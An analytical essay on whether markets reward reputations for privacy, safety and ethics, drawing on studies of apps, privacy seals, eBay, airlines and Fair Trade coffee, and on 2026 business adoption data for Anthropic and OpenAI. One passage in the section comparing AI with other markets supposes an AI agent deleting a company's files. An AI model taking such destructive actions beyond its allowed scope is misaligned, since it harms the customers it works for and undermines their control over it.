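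Meta's prices for its ad-free subscription are a poor guide to what customers would pay because regulators influenced the prices. Meta introduced the subscription to comply with European law and says it cut the price by 40 percent in response to regulators' demands. In Britain, it set the price to address guidance from the data protection regulator, according to its *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in the UK* (2025).

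The subscription also combines privacy with freedom from adverts, and a subscriber may simply be tired of adverts. The offer may disappoint someone who wants Meta to hold less information about her, because the promise covers advertising but not every other use of her data.

Meta's announcements don't include subscriber numbers. In 2024 the company said it expected most people to choose personalised adverts, which it called "the cornerstone of a free and inclusive internet". If Meta believes this, it has little reason to make its subscription attractive.

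Fortune (2024) reports that in July 2024, the European Commission accused Meta of breaching the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for very large online platforms, over the choice it was offering users. In November 2024, Meta added a free option with "less personalized ads". These ads are based on what a person looks at in that session, plus a few details such as age, gender and location. Some run for several seconds before people can skip them.

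The Commission ruled against Meta in April 2025 and fined it €200 million. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* explains that the decision covered only March to November 2024, when users had to either pay or accept personalised adverts. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) welcomed Meta's promise to give users a clearer choice from January 2026, and said this would be the first effective choice of its kind on Meta's social networks. heise online's *DMA* reports that Meta also kept the paid subscription.

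The dispute continued after the new screens appeared. In March 2026, the European consumer organisation BEUC said that Meta was still breaking competition, data protection and consumer law, according to Ta Nea's *Ευρωπαίοι καταναλωτές κατά Meta* (2026). The same month, Check My Ads and two other campaign groups urged the Commission, in *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026), to fine Meta repeatedly until it complied.

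### Why people might refuse to pay Meta

Even if hardly anyone subscribed, Europeans might still value privacy, because someone who values it at €5 a month would refuse to pay €5.99.

A person who values privacy highly may also refuse to buy it because she doesn't trust the seller. Meta has to sell its privacy promise to the people who worry most about how it uses data, and they may be the least likely to believe it.

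Others may resent paying for privacy because they think they already have a right to it, as Frederick suggested about the gift card experiment. People can also get some privacy for free by posting less or leaving. Since November 2024, they have also been able to choose the less personalised adverts, so a subscription now adds less privacy.

The design of the choice also matters. BEUC (2026) says that the November 2024 version presented the less personalised option late in the process, used unclear and biased wording, and had a layout that made the later steps seem unimportant. If BEUC is right, some people who wanted more privacy may never have noticed that they could have it for free.

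### What phone apps charge for data

Phone apps allow a better comparison because thousands of developers set their own prices. In 2012, Android users had to accept a list of permissions, such as access to their location or contacts, before installing an app. Kummer and Schulte (2019), in *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, studied 300,000 apps and concluded that cheaper apps ask for more sensitive permissions. They also found that, among apps with the same price and functions, people download the ones that ask for these permissions less often. An earlier working paper, Kummer and Schulte (2016), gives detailed figures.

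Half of the free apps asked for at least one permission that the researchers classed as a privacy risk, compared with 22 percent of paid apps. But free apps may also do different things, so Kummer and Schulte looked for apps that the same developer offered in a free and a paid version. They checked 496 pairs by hand to confirm that the two versions differed only in price, permissions and sometimes adverts. The free version asked for more sensitive permissions in 191 pairs, and the paid version asked for more in only one. Since the paid version worked without the additional permissions, developers probably asked for them in order to make money.

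The paid versions cost €1.18 on average. This is probably the study's closest figure to a market price for privacy, but paying often removed adverts too. In the other 304 pairs, both versions requested the same number of sensitive permissions, so paying brought no obvious gain in privacy. Few people paid in any case. The average paid version had about 2,900 installations, compared with about 294,000 for the average free version, although a few very popular apps may account for much of the difference.

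Among paid apps, those with sensitive permissions cost about 12 percent *more* than apps that were similar in other recorded ways. Unrecorded features may explain the difference, as with phone support in the online storage example. A running app may need access to a user's contacts to send her results to friends, and she may pay more for that feature.

Kummer and Schulte tried to remove this problem by following the same apps over several months. An app's price was about 10 percent lower when the app used a sensitive permission, or about 20 cents at the average price of €2.17. However, the price changed for fewer than 2 percent of paid apps during this time, and developers who changed permissions may have changed other things too.

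Apps with a sensitive permission had about as many installations as similar apps without one, but if the permission was unusual for that type of app, such as a weather app asking for contacts, the app had about 22 percent fewer. When Kummer and Schulte followed apps over time, the effects were much smaller. A sensitive permission reduced monthly growth in installations by about 2 percentage points, from an average of roughly 15 percent. In the hand-checked pairs, they couldn't distinguish the effect from chance.

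Users may have reacted weakly because the permission lists were hard to understand. Google warned that some permissions were "potentially malicious", and people avoided apps with these permissions more than apps with other sensitive permissions. This fits the shopping experiment in which people paid more for privacy when they saw simple ratings.

### How a trusted name can pay for itself in data

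By contrast, among apps from organisations that users already knew, such as banks, Facebook and Starbucks, those with sensitive permissions had more downloads than those without. Kummer and Schulte think that an established brand creates trust, and worry that this makes it harder for new developers to compete.

A company may earn more from its reputation by collecting data than by raising its price. Suppose a free app earns €2 per user from ordinary adverts and €2.40 if it can also use people's contacts. Suppose also that an unknown developer and a well-known company each have 1,000 users, and that asking for contacts would lose the developer 220 users and the company none. The developer would earn €1,872 if it asked and €2,000 if it didn't, so it is better off not asking. The well-known company can ask and earn €2,400. Its reputation is therefore worth €400, although both apps are free.

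This evidence is weaker than the comparison of free and paid versions. Well-known companies may make apps that do more, which would explain both the permissions and the downloads. The examples also include Facebook, so being well known is not the same as having a good reputation for privacy. People may have trusted these companies not to install harmful software, or wanted to use a service they already had an account with.

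Kummer and Schulte also found that sensitive permissions harmed paid apps less than free ones, perhaps because people trust a developer more when they pay it. Or people willing to give a shop their card details may worry less about privacy in general. The data are from 2012, before Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American government surveillance, and Android has since given users more control over permissions.

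### Apple and companies that sell privacy

Apple advertises privacy and charges high prices, but no study appears to have measured how much of an iPhone's price is due to Apple's reputation for privacy. Such a study would be difficult because iPhones also differ from other phones in their cameras, processors, software, resale value and prestige. Comparing iPhone models with each other wouldn't help, because Apple's reputation applies to all of them.

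In 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The change affected a great deal of advertising, and Meta still complains that it made it harder for small businesses to reach customers. But it doesn't show how much extra people would pay for privacy, because Apple included it in a free update for phones they already owned. A researcher could compare iPhone sales before and after the update with sales of rival phones, but would struggle to tell how many buyers came for the privacy, because Apple also released new models that year.

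Even when a company mainly sells privacy, it can be hard to tell whether its customers are paying for it. Proton, a Swiss company best known for its encrypted email service, earns its money from subscriptions instead of adverts. In 2023 it said that people had opened more than 100 million accounts, but that figure includes free ones. Proton encrypts free users' emails too, and its paid plans add things like storage and extra email addresses. Many subscribers may therefore be paying for the storage and not for better privacy.

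A subscription company may also need to charge more to replace the money it doesn't earn from advertising. Suppose an ordinary email service charges $3 a month and earns another $2 from adverts, while a private service charges $5 and shows none. The private service has a price premium of $2, but both companies earn $5 from each customer. If their costs are the same, privacy hasn't made the second company more profitable. Even if Proton's total revenue were very large, we couldn't tell from that figure how much customers were paying for its reputation.

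### What companies lose after a leak

Investors punish companies that leak data, but usually not by much. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Alessandro Acquisti, Allan Friedman and Rahul Telang, 2006) found that a company's shares fell by about 0.6 percent on average around the time the news came out. The loss soon shrank and was no longer distinguishable from chance. A 0.6 percent fall would still cost the shareholders of a $50 billion company $300 million.

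The type of data seems to matter. In *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found that shares fell by roughly 1 percent when attackers took customers' financial information, while other attacks had little effect. The fall was larger than the companies' direct costs could explain, and sales later grew more slowly at large firms and retailers. This suggests that some of the fall came from customers losing trust, not only from fines or repairs.

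Ramkumar Janakiraman, Joon Ho Lim and Rishika Rishika (2018), in *The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior*, compared a retailer's customers whose data had leaked with its other customers. Those whose data had leaked cut their spending significantly after the announcement. Many of them also moved to parts of the business that the breach had not affected, such as another way of ordering, so the retailer kept some of their business. Loyal customers reacted less strongly. The other customers could have read about the leak and spent less too, so the comparison may understate how much the retailer lost.

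These losses give companies a good reason to be careful, even if no customer ever pays more for privacy. Suppose the $50 billion company can cut its yearly chance of a leak from 2 percent to 1 percent. If a leak would cost its owners $300 million, that cut is worth $3 million a year to them.

But a penalty for failing does not prove that being careful earns a premium. Suppose ten storage companies each charge $10 a month. One of them leaks its customers' files and has to cut its price to $8 to keep customers from leaving. None of the other nine can charge $11 for keeping files safe, because customers can get the same thing for $10 from eight others. The careful companies may gain some customers, but at the same $10 price.

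Customers also can't tell which of the nine are careful and which have just been lucky, so a company that wants to charge more for being careful needs some other way to prove that it is.

### The privacy seal that careless websites wanted

Privacy seals were supposed to provide this proof. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged websites that met its rules up to $7,999 a year to display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that websites with the seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

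Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each website a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed programs that websites offered for download and searched them for spyware.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
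|---|---|---|---|
| Websites with the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Websites without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal helps a customer only if trustworthy websites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy websites had this seal, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy ones, so a customer who understood these figures would have been more suspicious of a website that displayed it.

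Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which a deal attracts the people the other side least wants. Websites with something to hide gain most from looking honest, and if the certifier rarely checks them, they can get a seal as easily as anyone else. TRUSTe relied mostly on what websites said about themselves. It also depended on their fees, so it lost money in the short run by turning websites away.

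TRUSTe's handling of complaints supports this account. Between January 2003 and the time of Edelman's research, it received 3,416 complaints from users and concluded that none required a website to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found no problem. New York's attorney general later discovered that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, although its privacy policy promised not to.

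There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor tested for junk email and harmful software, while TRUSTe mainly required websites to explain how they collected and used data, so a website could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman argues that customers saw the seal as a sign of general honesty, which seems likely. The gap also depends on which websites he counted. In a separate list of 1,554 websites that had the seal in January 2006, 3.4 percent were untrustworthy, rather than 5.4 percent.

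Part of the difference may exist because TRUSTe's customers ran complicated websites, which had more ways to fail the tests. When Edelman compared only websites that offered downloads or email forms, the difference became smaller but did not disappear.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of his findings. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. These figures suggest that TRUSTe did some checking before awarding the seal, but they don't show whether websites followed the rules afterwards.

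Edelman suggests that customers were slow to learn that the seal was a bad sign, which would explain why websites kept paying for it. The first websites to join were trustworthy, so the seal gained a good reputation that later members could exploit. None of the 28 websites with the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, and the untrustworthy share rose over the following years, though not steadily. But he had no test results from the 1990s, so he had to assume that websites that behaved badly later had always done so.

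Microsoft and eBay also displayed the seal, which probably made it more convincing on unfamiliar websites. Edelman cites research finding that sellers with seals on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers. Customers may therefore have paid a premium for trust to any seller with a seal, even a careless one.

A rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of a long-established American network of business bureaus, did better. Only three of the 287 websites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy, although that is too few to be sure the seal was a good sign. BBBOnLine required applicants to join a local bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record. These checks were slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote. It later stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because so few websites wanted to take part. Stricter checks made the seal more informative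 but less attractive to the websites that had to pay for it.

The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that between 2006 and 2013, TRUSTe failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised. TRUSTe settled in 2014 and agreed to pay $200,000.

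## What reputations for safety and ethics have earned in other markets

On eBay, buyers were willing to pay an established seller about 8 percent more than unknown sellers for equivalent goods. Airlines seem to have earned much less from being safe, although their passengers' lives depend on it. Some shoppers also pay extra to help strangers, but in the best study of this, after a price rise on two coffees, one kept its buyers and the other lost many.

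Each of these markets corresponds to a single part of an AI developer's reputation. eBay ratings reflect sellers' honesty, airline safety protects the customer, and Fair Trade coffee benefits people other than the customer.

### One seller with eight names

Most studies of reputation compare different sellers, who may also differ in the quality of their goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author, sold vintage postcards on eBay, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. He had good ratings from more than 2,000 buyers and a bad rating from one. For the experiment, he opened seven new accounts with no ratings.

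Swanson sorted postcards into 200 pairs of similar lots and used a random device to choose which lot in each pair he would sell under his established name. He listed the lots in each pair two weeks apart with the same starting price and gave every buyer the same service. Each account had its own page design so buyers wouldn't notice the experiment.

Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1 percent more when Swanson used his established name, or roughly $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. He also sold 63 percent of the lots he listed under that name, compared with 56 percent of the others. Few studies come closer to measuring a reputation premium, because he kept the goods and service as similar as he could. But the true premium could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 19 percent.

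Some of the premium may have come from repeat customers. Buyers who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 17 percent of the bidders on his established account and 11 percent on the new ones. Their own good experience with him may have influenced them more than his public score. A company can earn money from either, but only a public reputation will help it with new customers.

Bad ratings had no detectable effect. The researchers bought postcards from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints on each, saying the goods were not as described. In 35 further pairs, the accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, and prices did not clearly differ. With so few sales, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Resnick and colleagues think most buyers never saw the complaints, because the only figure eBay displayed next to each lot was the number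 of good ratings minus the number of bad ones. They cite another study in which the percentage of bad ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003. Shoppers in Pittsburgh likewise paid more for privacy when they could see a rating next to the price.

A few good ratings didn't help the new accounts either. On eBay, a dishonest seller can abandon a bad record and open a new account, so buyers have a reason to distrust even honest newcomers. A large company can't change its name so easily, which should make its past behaviour more informative.

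### What airlines lose after a crash

Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs from a crash, so any financial penalty has to come mainly from lost customers. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared demand after crashes with the demand airlines would otherwise have expected. Crashes had little or no effect on demand before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978. After deregulation, there was only weak evidence of an effect, a temporary loss worth about 15 percent of one month's revenue.

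Passengers could have good reason to react so little. Suppose a careless airline has a crash that kills everyone on board once in every million flights, and a careful airline has one in every two million. A passenger who thinks an airline is equally likely to be careless or careful should put her risk of death at 0.75 in a million per flight. If the airline then crashes, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is careless to two-thirds, which raises her estimated risk to 0.83 in a million. If she would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, the crash makes a ticket worth only 83 cents less to her. Even if she knew which airlines were careful, she would pay just $5 more to fly with one of them than with a careless one.

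The same figures show that a premium can reflect very little of the harm a disaster does. A passenger who would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death values her life at $10 million, so a crash that kills 100 people like her costs $1 billion. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that a crash reduced the value of the airline's shares by about $4.5 million on average, which is a tiny fraction of that harm even after allowing for inflation since the 1980s.

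*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, 1989) found that an airline's shares fell after crashes for which it was to blame, but not after other crashes. This makes sense if investors expect passengers to consider the cause. A badly trained pilot suggests that the airline may have others, but passengers have no reason to switch after a crash that could have happened to any airline.

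Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that share prices encourage safety at all. They found that airline share prices moved sharply after accidents, but attributed this to investors using the shares as short-term investments. If they are right, an airline's managers would learn little from its share price about how much passengers value safety.

According to the economist Ian Savage, safety is arguably the most important quality of an airline, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly. His models suggest airlines could make more money by offering different levels of safety, much as they sell different classes of seat, but he says serious market failures make the real industry different. One likely obstacle is that passengers can compare legroom far more easily than crash risk.

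Car buyers also seem to forget safety problems quickly. Hammond (2013), cited in *Willingness to Pay for Brand Reputation* (Che, Katayama and Lee, 2019), found that large safety recalls had effects on used-car prices that were small, short-lived and possibly due to chance. A recall may reassure buyers as well as alarm them, because the manufacturer repairs the fault for free.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

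Restaurant hygiene grades show how customers can respond to safety information without waiting for a disaster. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades based on hygiene inspections, and many had to display their grade cards where customers could see them before going in. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that the cards made customers more sensitive to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C.

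These figures measure revenue, not prices, so a cleaner restaurant may have attracted more diners without charging more. Inspection scores also improved after the cards appeared. When most restaurants in a street have an A, the grade no longer gives any of them an advantage over its neighbours, although customers still get cleaner kitchens.

In later work (2009), Jin and Leslie found that concern for reputation also encourages restaurants to keep their kitchens clean. A restaurant with many regular customers has more to lose from a bad grade than one that serves tourists who come only once.

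Governments in several countries publish crash-test ratings for new cars, which let buyers compare their safety. It is hard to measure how much more buyers pay for a good rating, because a car that does well may also be newer, heavier or more comfortable.

### Should a company talk about safety?

Airlines decided long ago that advertising their safety frightened passengers more than it reassured them. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that AI companies should draw the same conclusion. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who traced the unwritten rules against hinting at danger back to the 1930s. Airlines must still give safety briefings, but many have turned them into short films and songs.

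Gioino thinks Amodei is making a mistake that public relations agencies know well. By repeatedly presenting Anthropic as the safe AI company, he reminds people that AI might be dangerous and implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe. She cites polls showing that the public is becoming more suspicious. In a Gallup poll, nearly half of American adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up sharply from the year before.

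But Amodei has written that people dislike AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, and not because executives talk about risks. The polls can't show which explanation is right, and people may also have become more negative because they fear for their jobs or have used AI and found it disappointing. Another poll that Gioino cites found that more than three-quarters of Americans trust AI only rarely or sometimes, even though its use is still growing.

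The comparison with airlines also has an important weakness. Passengers can stop thinking about safety partly because regulators inspect every airline and can ground a dangerous one. This reassures passengers even about airlines that say nothing about safety, whereas a cautious customer may have no assurance about an AI developer that says nothing.

Advertising safety has also worked for some companies that sell dangerous products. Volvo has advertised the safety of its cars for decades. Drivers may find this less frightening than airline passengers would because they feel in control, or because Volvo can point to something specific, such as a better seat belt. An AI developer is unlikely to scare a bank by mentioning data leaks, since the bank's risk managers already think about them as part of their job. The airlines' experience seems more relevant to advertising AI to the general public.

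### Paying more for Fair Trade coffee

Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers in poorer countries a minimum price and bans forced and child labour, but it gives customers no direct benefit. If many people pay extra for it, it is more plausible that customers would also pay extra for AI safety that protects strangers.

In a 2006 survey of American coffee buyers, more than 75 percent said they would pay at least 50 cents extra per pound for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay a dollar or more. For *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira tested this in 26 American supermarkets in 2008 and 2009.

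The experiment used the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, which the shops sold loose from bins. For four weeks, half the shops put a Fair Trade label on the bins, while the other half used a label of the same size and colour with only the coffee supplier's brand name. The shops then swapped labels for another four weeks. The brand-name label served as a control, because any new label might attract attention and raise sales.

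The Fair Trade label increased combined sales of the two coffees by about 10 percent at the usual prices. Sales of a similar dark roast without the label fell by about 9 percent, so some shoppers probably switched. Many people, then, will choose the more ethical product if it costs no more.

In a second experiment, the researchers raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound in half the shops at a time. Every bin now had a Fair Trade label, and where the price had risen, the label linked the higher price to Fair Trade. Shoppers reacted very differently to the two price rises.

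| | French Roast | Coffee blend |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price per pound | $11.99 | $10.99 |
| Price in the experiment | $12.99 | $11.99 |
| Price rise | 8% | 9% |
| Change in sales | About 2% higher | About 30% lower |

French Roast buyers seem to have accepted the higher price because of the label. Past sales suggest that demand for these coffees normally changes by about 4 percent for every 1 percent change in price, so an ordinary 8 percent rise might have cut sales by about a third. But those figures come from temporary discounts, and people may respond differently to a price rise. The result is also imprecise. The true effect on French Roast sales could plausibly be between a 12 percent fall and a 19 percent rise.

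For the coffee blend, the label made no apparent difference to how buyers reacted to the price. Many seem to have switched to Colombian Supremo, the only other loose coffee that still cost $10.99. The most natural explanation is that the cheaper coffee attracted people who cared more about price. If a $1 price increase cuts sales by 30 percent, it raises the shop's profit from the blend only if the shop normally makes less than about $2.33 a pound. So a company might earn a premium for ethics from customers who already choose expensive products, but lose money by charging everyone more.

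Not all of the extra money shoppers pay for an ethical product goes to the cause. Hainmueller and colleagues report that Fair Trade farmers received 20 cents a pound above the market price for coffee, much less than the $1 premium shoppers paid in the experiment. Certification has other costs, but a shop could probably have kept part of the difference. Before the experiment, however, the supermarket chain charged no more for its Fair Trade coffee than for similar coffees, and most large American coffee retailers did the same. They may have thought the label was more useful for attracting customers than for raising prices.

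Studies of other ethical products point in the same direction, although their designs are weaker. In *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, Hiscox and Smyth found that labels about good working conditions on towels and candles had a substantial positive effect in a New York shop. But they had no meaningless label for comparison, so shoppers may have responded partly to the presence of a label rather than its message. On eBay, items whose sellers promised part of the price to charity sold for more than similar items, and the premium rose with the size of the donation.

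Someone who buys a pound of Fair Trade coffee helps farmers a little whatever other shoppers do, but an AI customer who pays extra for safety to prevent a catastrophe has almost no effect unless many others pay too. The coffee buyer also doesn't have to trust the company's own claims, because an outside organisation inspects farms and checks contracts.

### When one company's scandal hurts its rivals

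In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests. About 500,000 of its diesel cars contained software that reduced pollution only during a test. On the road, one model had emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the legal limit. This pollution mostly harmed people other than Volkswagen's customers.

Volkswagen's emissions scandal lowered the prices of even those used Volkswagens that had no cheating software. Che and colleagues compared eBay auctions of these cars with auctions of other makes, before and after the scandal became public. The scandal had changed nothing about these Volkswagens except their maker's reputation, yet prices fell by about 14 percent for older diesels and 9 percent for petrol cars.

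This is strong evidence that a company can lose money over harm to strangers, but buyers may also have had selfish reasons to pay less. They may have worried that Volkswagen had lied about reliability as well as emissions, or that the car would resell for less. An AI developer that concealed a danger to the public could lose customers such as banks in the same way, because they would wonder what else it was hiding.

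Buyers in Taiwan punished Volkswagen less severely. *The Impact of Volkswagen Dieselgate on the Taiwanese Automotive Market* (Kuo and Shu, 2021) found that the company's quarterly sales to private buyers fell by more than 20 percent but recovered after a year, while business buyers did not react. This gives AI developers a reason to doubt that companies care more about a supplier's record than households do, although a firm choosing cars has less reason to worry about emissions than a bank has to worry about data leaks.

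The Volkswagen emissions scandal also seems to have hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. German carmakers had long advertised "German engineering" as a shared strength. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019) found that US sales growth at BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart fell by about 9 percentage points after the scandal, compared with brands from other countries.

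Two effects pushed the three other German brands' sales in opposite directions. Some people who no longer wanted a Volkswagen bought another German car instead, which Bachmann and colleagues estimate would have raised the three brands' sales by about 11 percent on its own. But people also thought less of German cars in general, which alone would have reduced sales by about 35 percent. Together, the effects reduced the brands' annual sales by about 23.5 percent, or $7.7 billion.

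The exact size of the damage is uncertain because it comes from a statistical model of how people choose cars, and the model's estimate of the fall in the other German brands' appeal is imprecise. Che and colleagues found no significant change in the prices of other major makers' used cars, and Kuo and Shu found no damage to other German brands in Taiwan. But favourable comments about the innocent German brands became rarer on Twitter, though internet searches for them showed no sign that people suspected them of cheating too.

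Where companies do share a reputation, each has too little reason to protect it. A careful company pays the whole cost of its precautions, but some of the benefit goes to its rivals. It can also lose customers because a rival was careless. Careful companies therefore have a commercial reason to support rules that bind every company, even if no customer would pay more for their precautions.

AI developers probably share a reputation to some extent, since pollsters ask people whether they trust "AI" and most people know little about the differences between companies. A serious accident at one developer could send some of its customers to a safer rival, but it could also make some of the rival's customers give up on AI. The rival would gain overall only if the customers it won spent more than the customers it lost.

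### What AI has in common with these markets

Customers quickly learn how well an AI system does everyday work, just as eBay buyers soon learn whether their postcards arrived in good condition. But most customers will never experience a serious safety failure, as most airline passengers never experience a crash. A developer may therefore earn a premium for reliability long before it earns one for preventing disasters.

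Public ratings could help, as they did in Los Angeles, where letter grades in restaurant windows let customers identify dirty kitchens without getting sick first. AI buyers can consult plenty of rankings of what models can do, but no safety rating as simple and official as those grades. Such a rating would also need to be hard to cheat. Volkswagen's diesels passed official tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested.

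Fault is often harder to establish for AI accidents than for air crashes, which official investigators examine and publish findings on. When an AI agent deletes a company's files, the developer may blame the company's settings, and the company may blame the model. Customers who can't tell who is right may forgive a careless developer or hold the accident against every developer.

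## Do buyers of AI reward a reputation for safety?

Many businesses started paying Anthropic in the spring of 2026, soon after it refused to let the US military use its models without limits. Some may have admired the refusal, but Anthropic was already gaining customers quickly. OpenAI, which made its own agreement with the military and later had a serious accident, had as large a share of business customers in October 2026 as a year earlier.

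These events are imperfect natural experiments, because products, prices and politics changed at the same time.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the last week of February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a dispute with the Department of Defense. OpenAI's own agreement with the department led to a public backlash. Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in a day, and Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store.

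These figures sound more dramatic than they are. If 1 in every 1,000 users normally deletes an app on a given day, a 295 percent rise means that about 4 in 1,000 delete it and 996 keep it. A high app store rank mostly reflects recent downloads, so it shows that many people tried Claude, not that they kept using it. Both apps are free to download, so the figures contain no information about price. OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users by late 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), so any lasting boycott can have involved only a small part of its audience.

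The dispute was also an odd test of a reputation for safety. Anthropic had refused to permit certain uses of its models, but that doesn't show that they fail less often or are harder for criminals to misuse. In the same week, it loosened its pledge to pause development. A customer who followed both stories might have decided that Anthropic had become more willing to defy the government but less cautious about catastrophes. An American who switched to Claude may have wanted to protect herself from surveillance, to protect other people, or to show opposition to the President.

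### What businesses bought

The most detailed evidence on business customers comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software. Every month it publishes the share of its customers that pay each AI developer, using data from more than 70,000 American businesses.

Anthropic's growth was speeding up well before the dispute. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* put Anthropic's share of businesses at 14.3 percent in October 2025, and Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported a gain of 0.8 percentage points in November. The share then rose by 1.6 points in December, 2.8 in January and 4.9 in February. The dispute reached a crisis only at the end of February, so it can't explain much of that month's gain.

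In March, Anthropic gained a record 6.3 points. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) says businesses "shrugged" off the government's decision to label the company a security risk. That seems right, at least for Ramp's customers. It is much harder to tell whether the dispute helped. If Anthropic would otherwise have repeated February's gain, the dispute added 1.4 points. But each month's gain since November had been at least 1.7 times the one before. If that pattern had continued, Anthropic would have gained more than 8 points in March, and the dispute would seem to have reduced its gain by about 2 points. Growth can't keep accelerating that fast for long, so the second estimate probably overstates the loss. Still, the data fit a small benefit, no effect or a small loss.

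Ramp changed its method in the edition for May, so the figures from before and after need separate columns.

| Month | Anthropic, old method | OpenAI, old method | Anthropic, new method | OpenAI, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | 16.6% | 40.6% |
| November 2025 | 15.1% | 34.8% | | |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% | | |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | | |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | about 35% | | |
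| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% | | |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| May 2026 | | | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| June 2026 | | | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July 2026 | | | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August 2026 | | | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September 2026 | | | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October 2026 | | | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp's change of method matters because its old figures seemed to show customers leaving OpenAI. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that OpenAI's share fell by 2.9 points in April and that Anthropic overtook it for the first time. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* then introduced a method that better captures large companies' spending. The changes it reports for May imply that OpenAI was still ahead in April, by 39.6 percent to 38.5 percent. The old method may have missed some customers who were still paying OpenAI.

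According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI's share under the new method was 40.6 percent in both October 2025 and October 2026, while Anthropic's rose from 16.6 to 44.8 percent. So Anthropic could grow without OpenAI losing business customers overall. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that in January about 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and that about 4 percent of business customers left each company every month. Most businesses that started buying from Anthropic were adding a second supplier, which doesn't necessarily mean they had lost trust in the first.

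### Why Claude sold well at a higher price

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, provided the most interesting evidence for a premium in March. In *How did Anthropic do it?*, he compared Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with OpenAI's Codex. He judged them roughly comparable, though Codex was cheaper and arguably better on certain benchmarks. Yet Anthropic won about 70 percent of its contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time.

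Kharazian suggested that Anthropic might have become "cool". He mentioned that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had both started using Claude after the backlash over OpenAI's military agreement. He thought choosing Claude might be becoming a way for people to show who they are, like the coloured bubbles that distinguish iPhone owners in text messages.

Buyers could be paying a real premium for something other than safety. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon may have made it fashionable, but people who pay for fashion would keep paying if the model became less safe and stayed popular. The timing also fits poorly, because Kharazian was explaining February's sales and the backlash began only after most of that month had passed.

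A shortage of computing power may also have kept Claude's price up. Anthropic was limiting how much customers could use Claude because it couldn't meet demand. A seller with more customers than it can serve has little reason to match a cheaper rival's price. The shortage existed because so many companies wanted Claude, but they may have wanted it for its programming ability rather than its reputation for safety.

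Programming accounts for most of this market. In October, engineering teams made up 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Two programming tools with similar benchmark scores can still differ in ways that engineers notice after a week, so products that are "roughly comparable" may well differ in quality. The same edition reports that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gained 2.2 percentage points in October to reach 6.3 percent of businesses. Kharazian thinks it is following Anthropic's path, with a good programming product and a popular agent. SpaceXAI has not built its reputation on caution, which suggests that a developer can grow this way without being known for safety.

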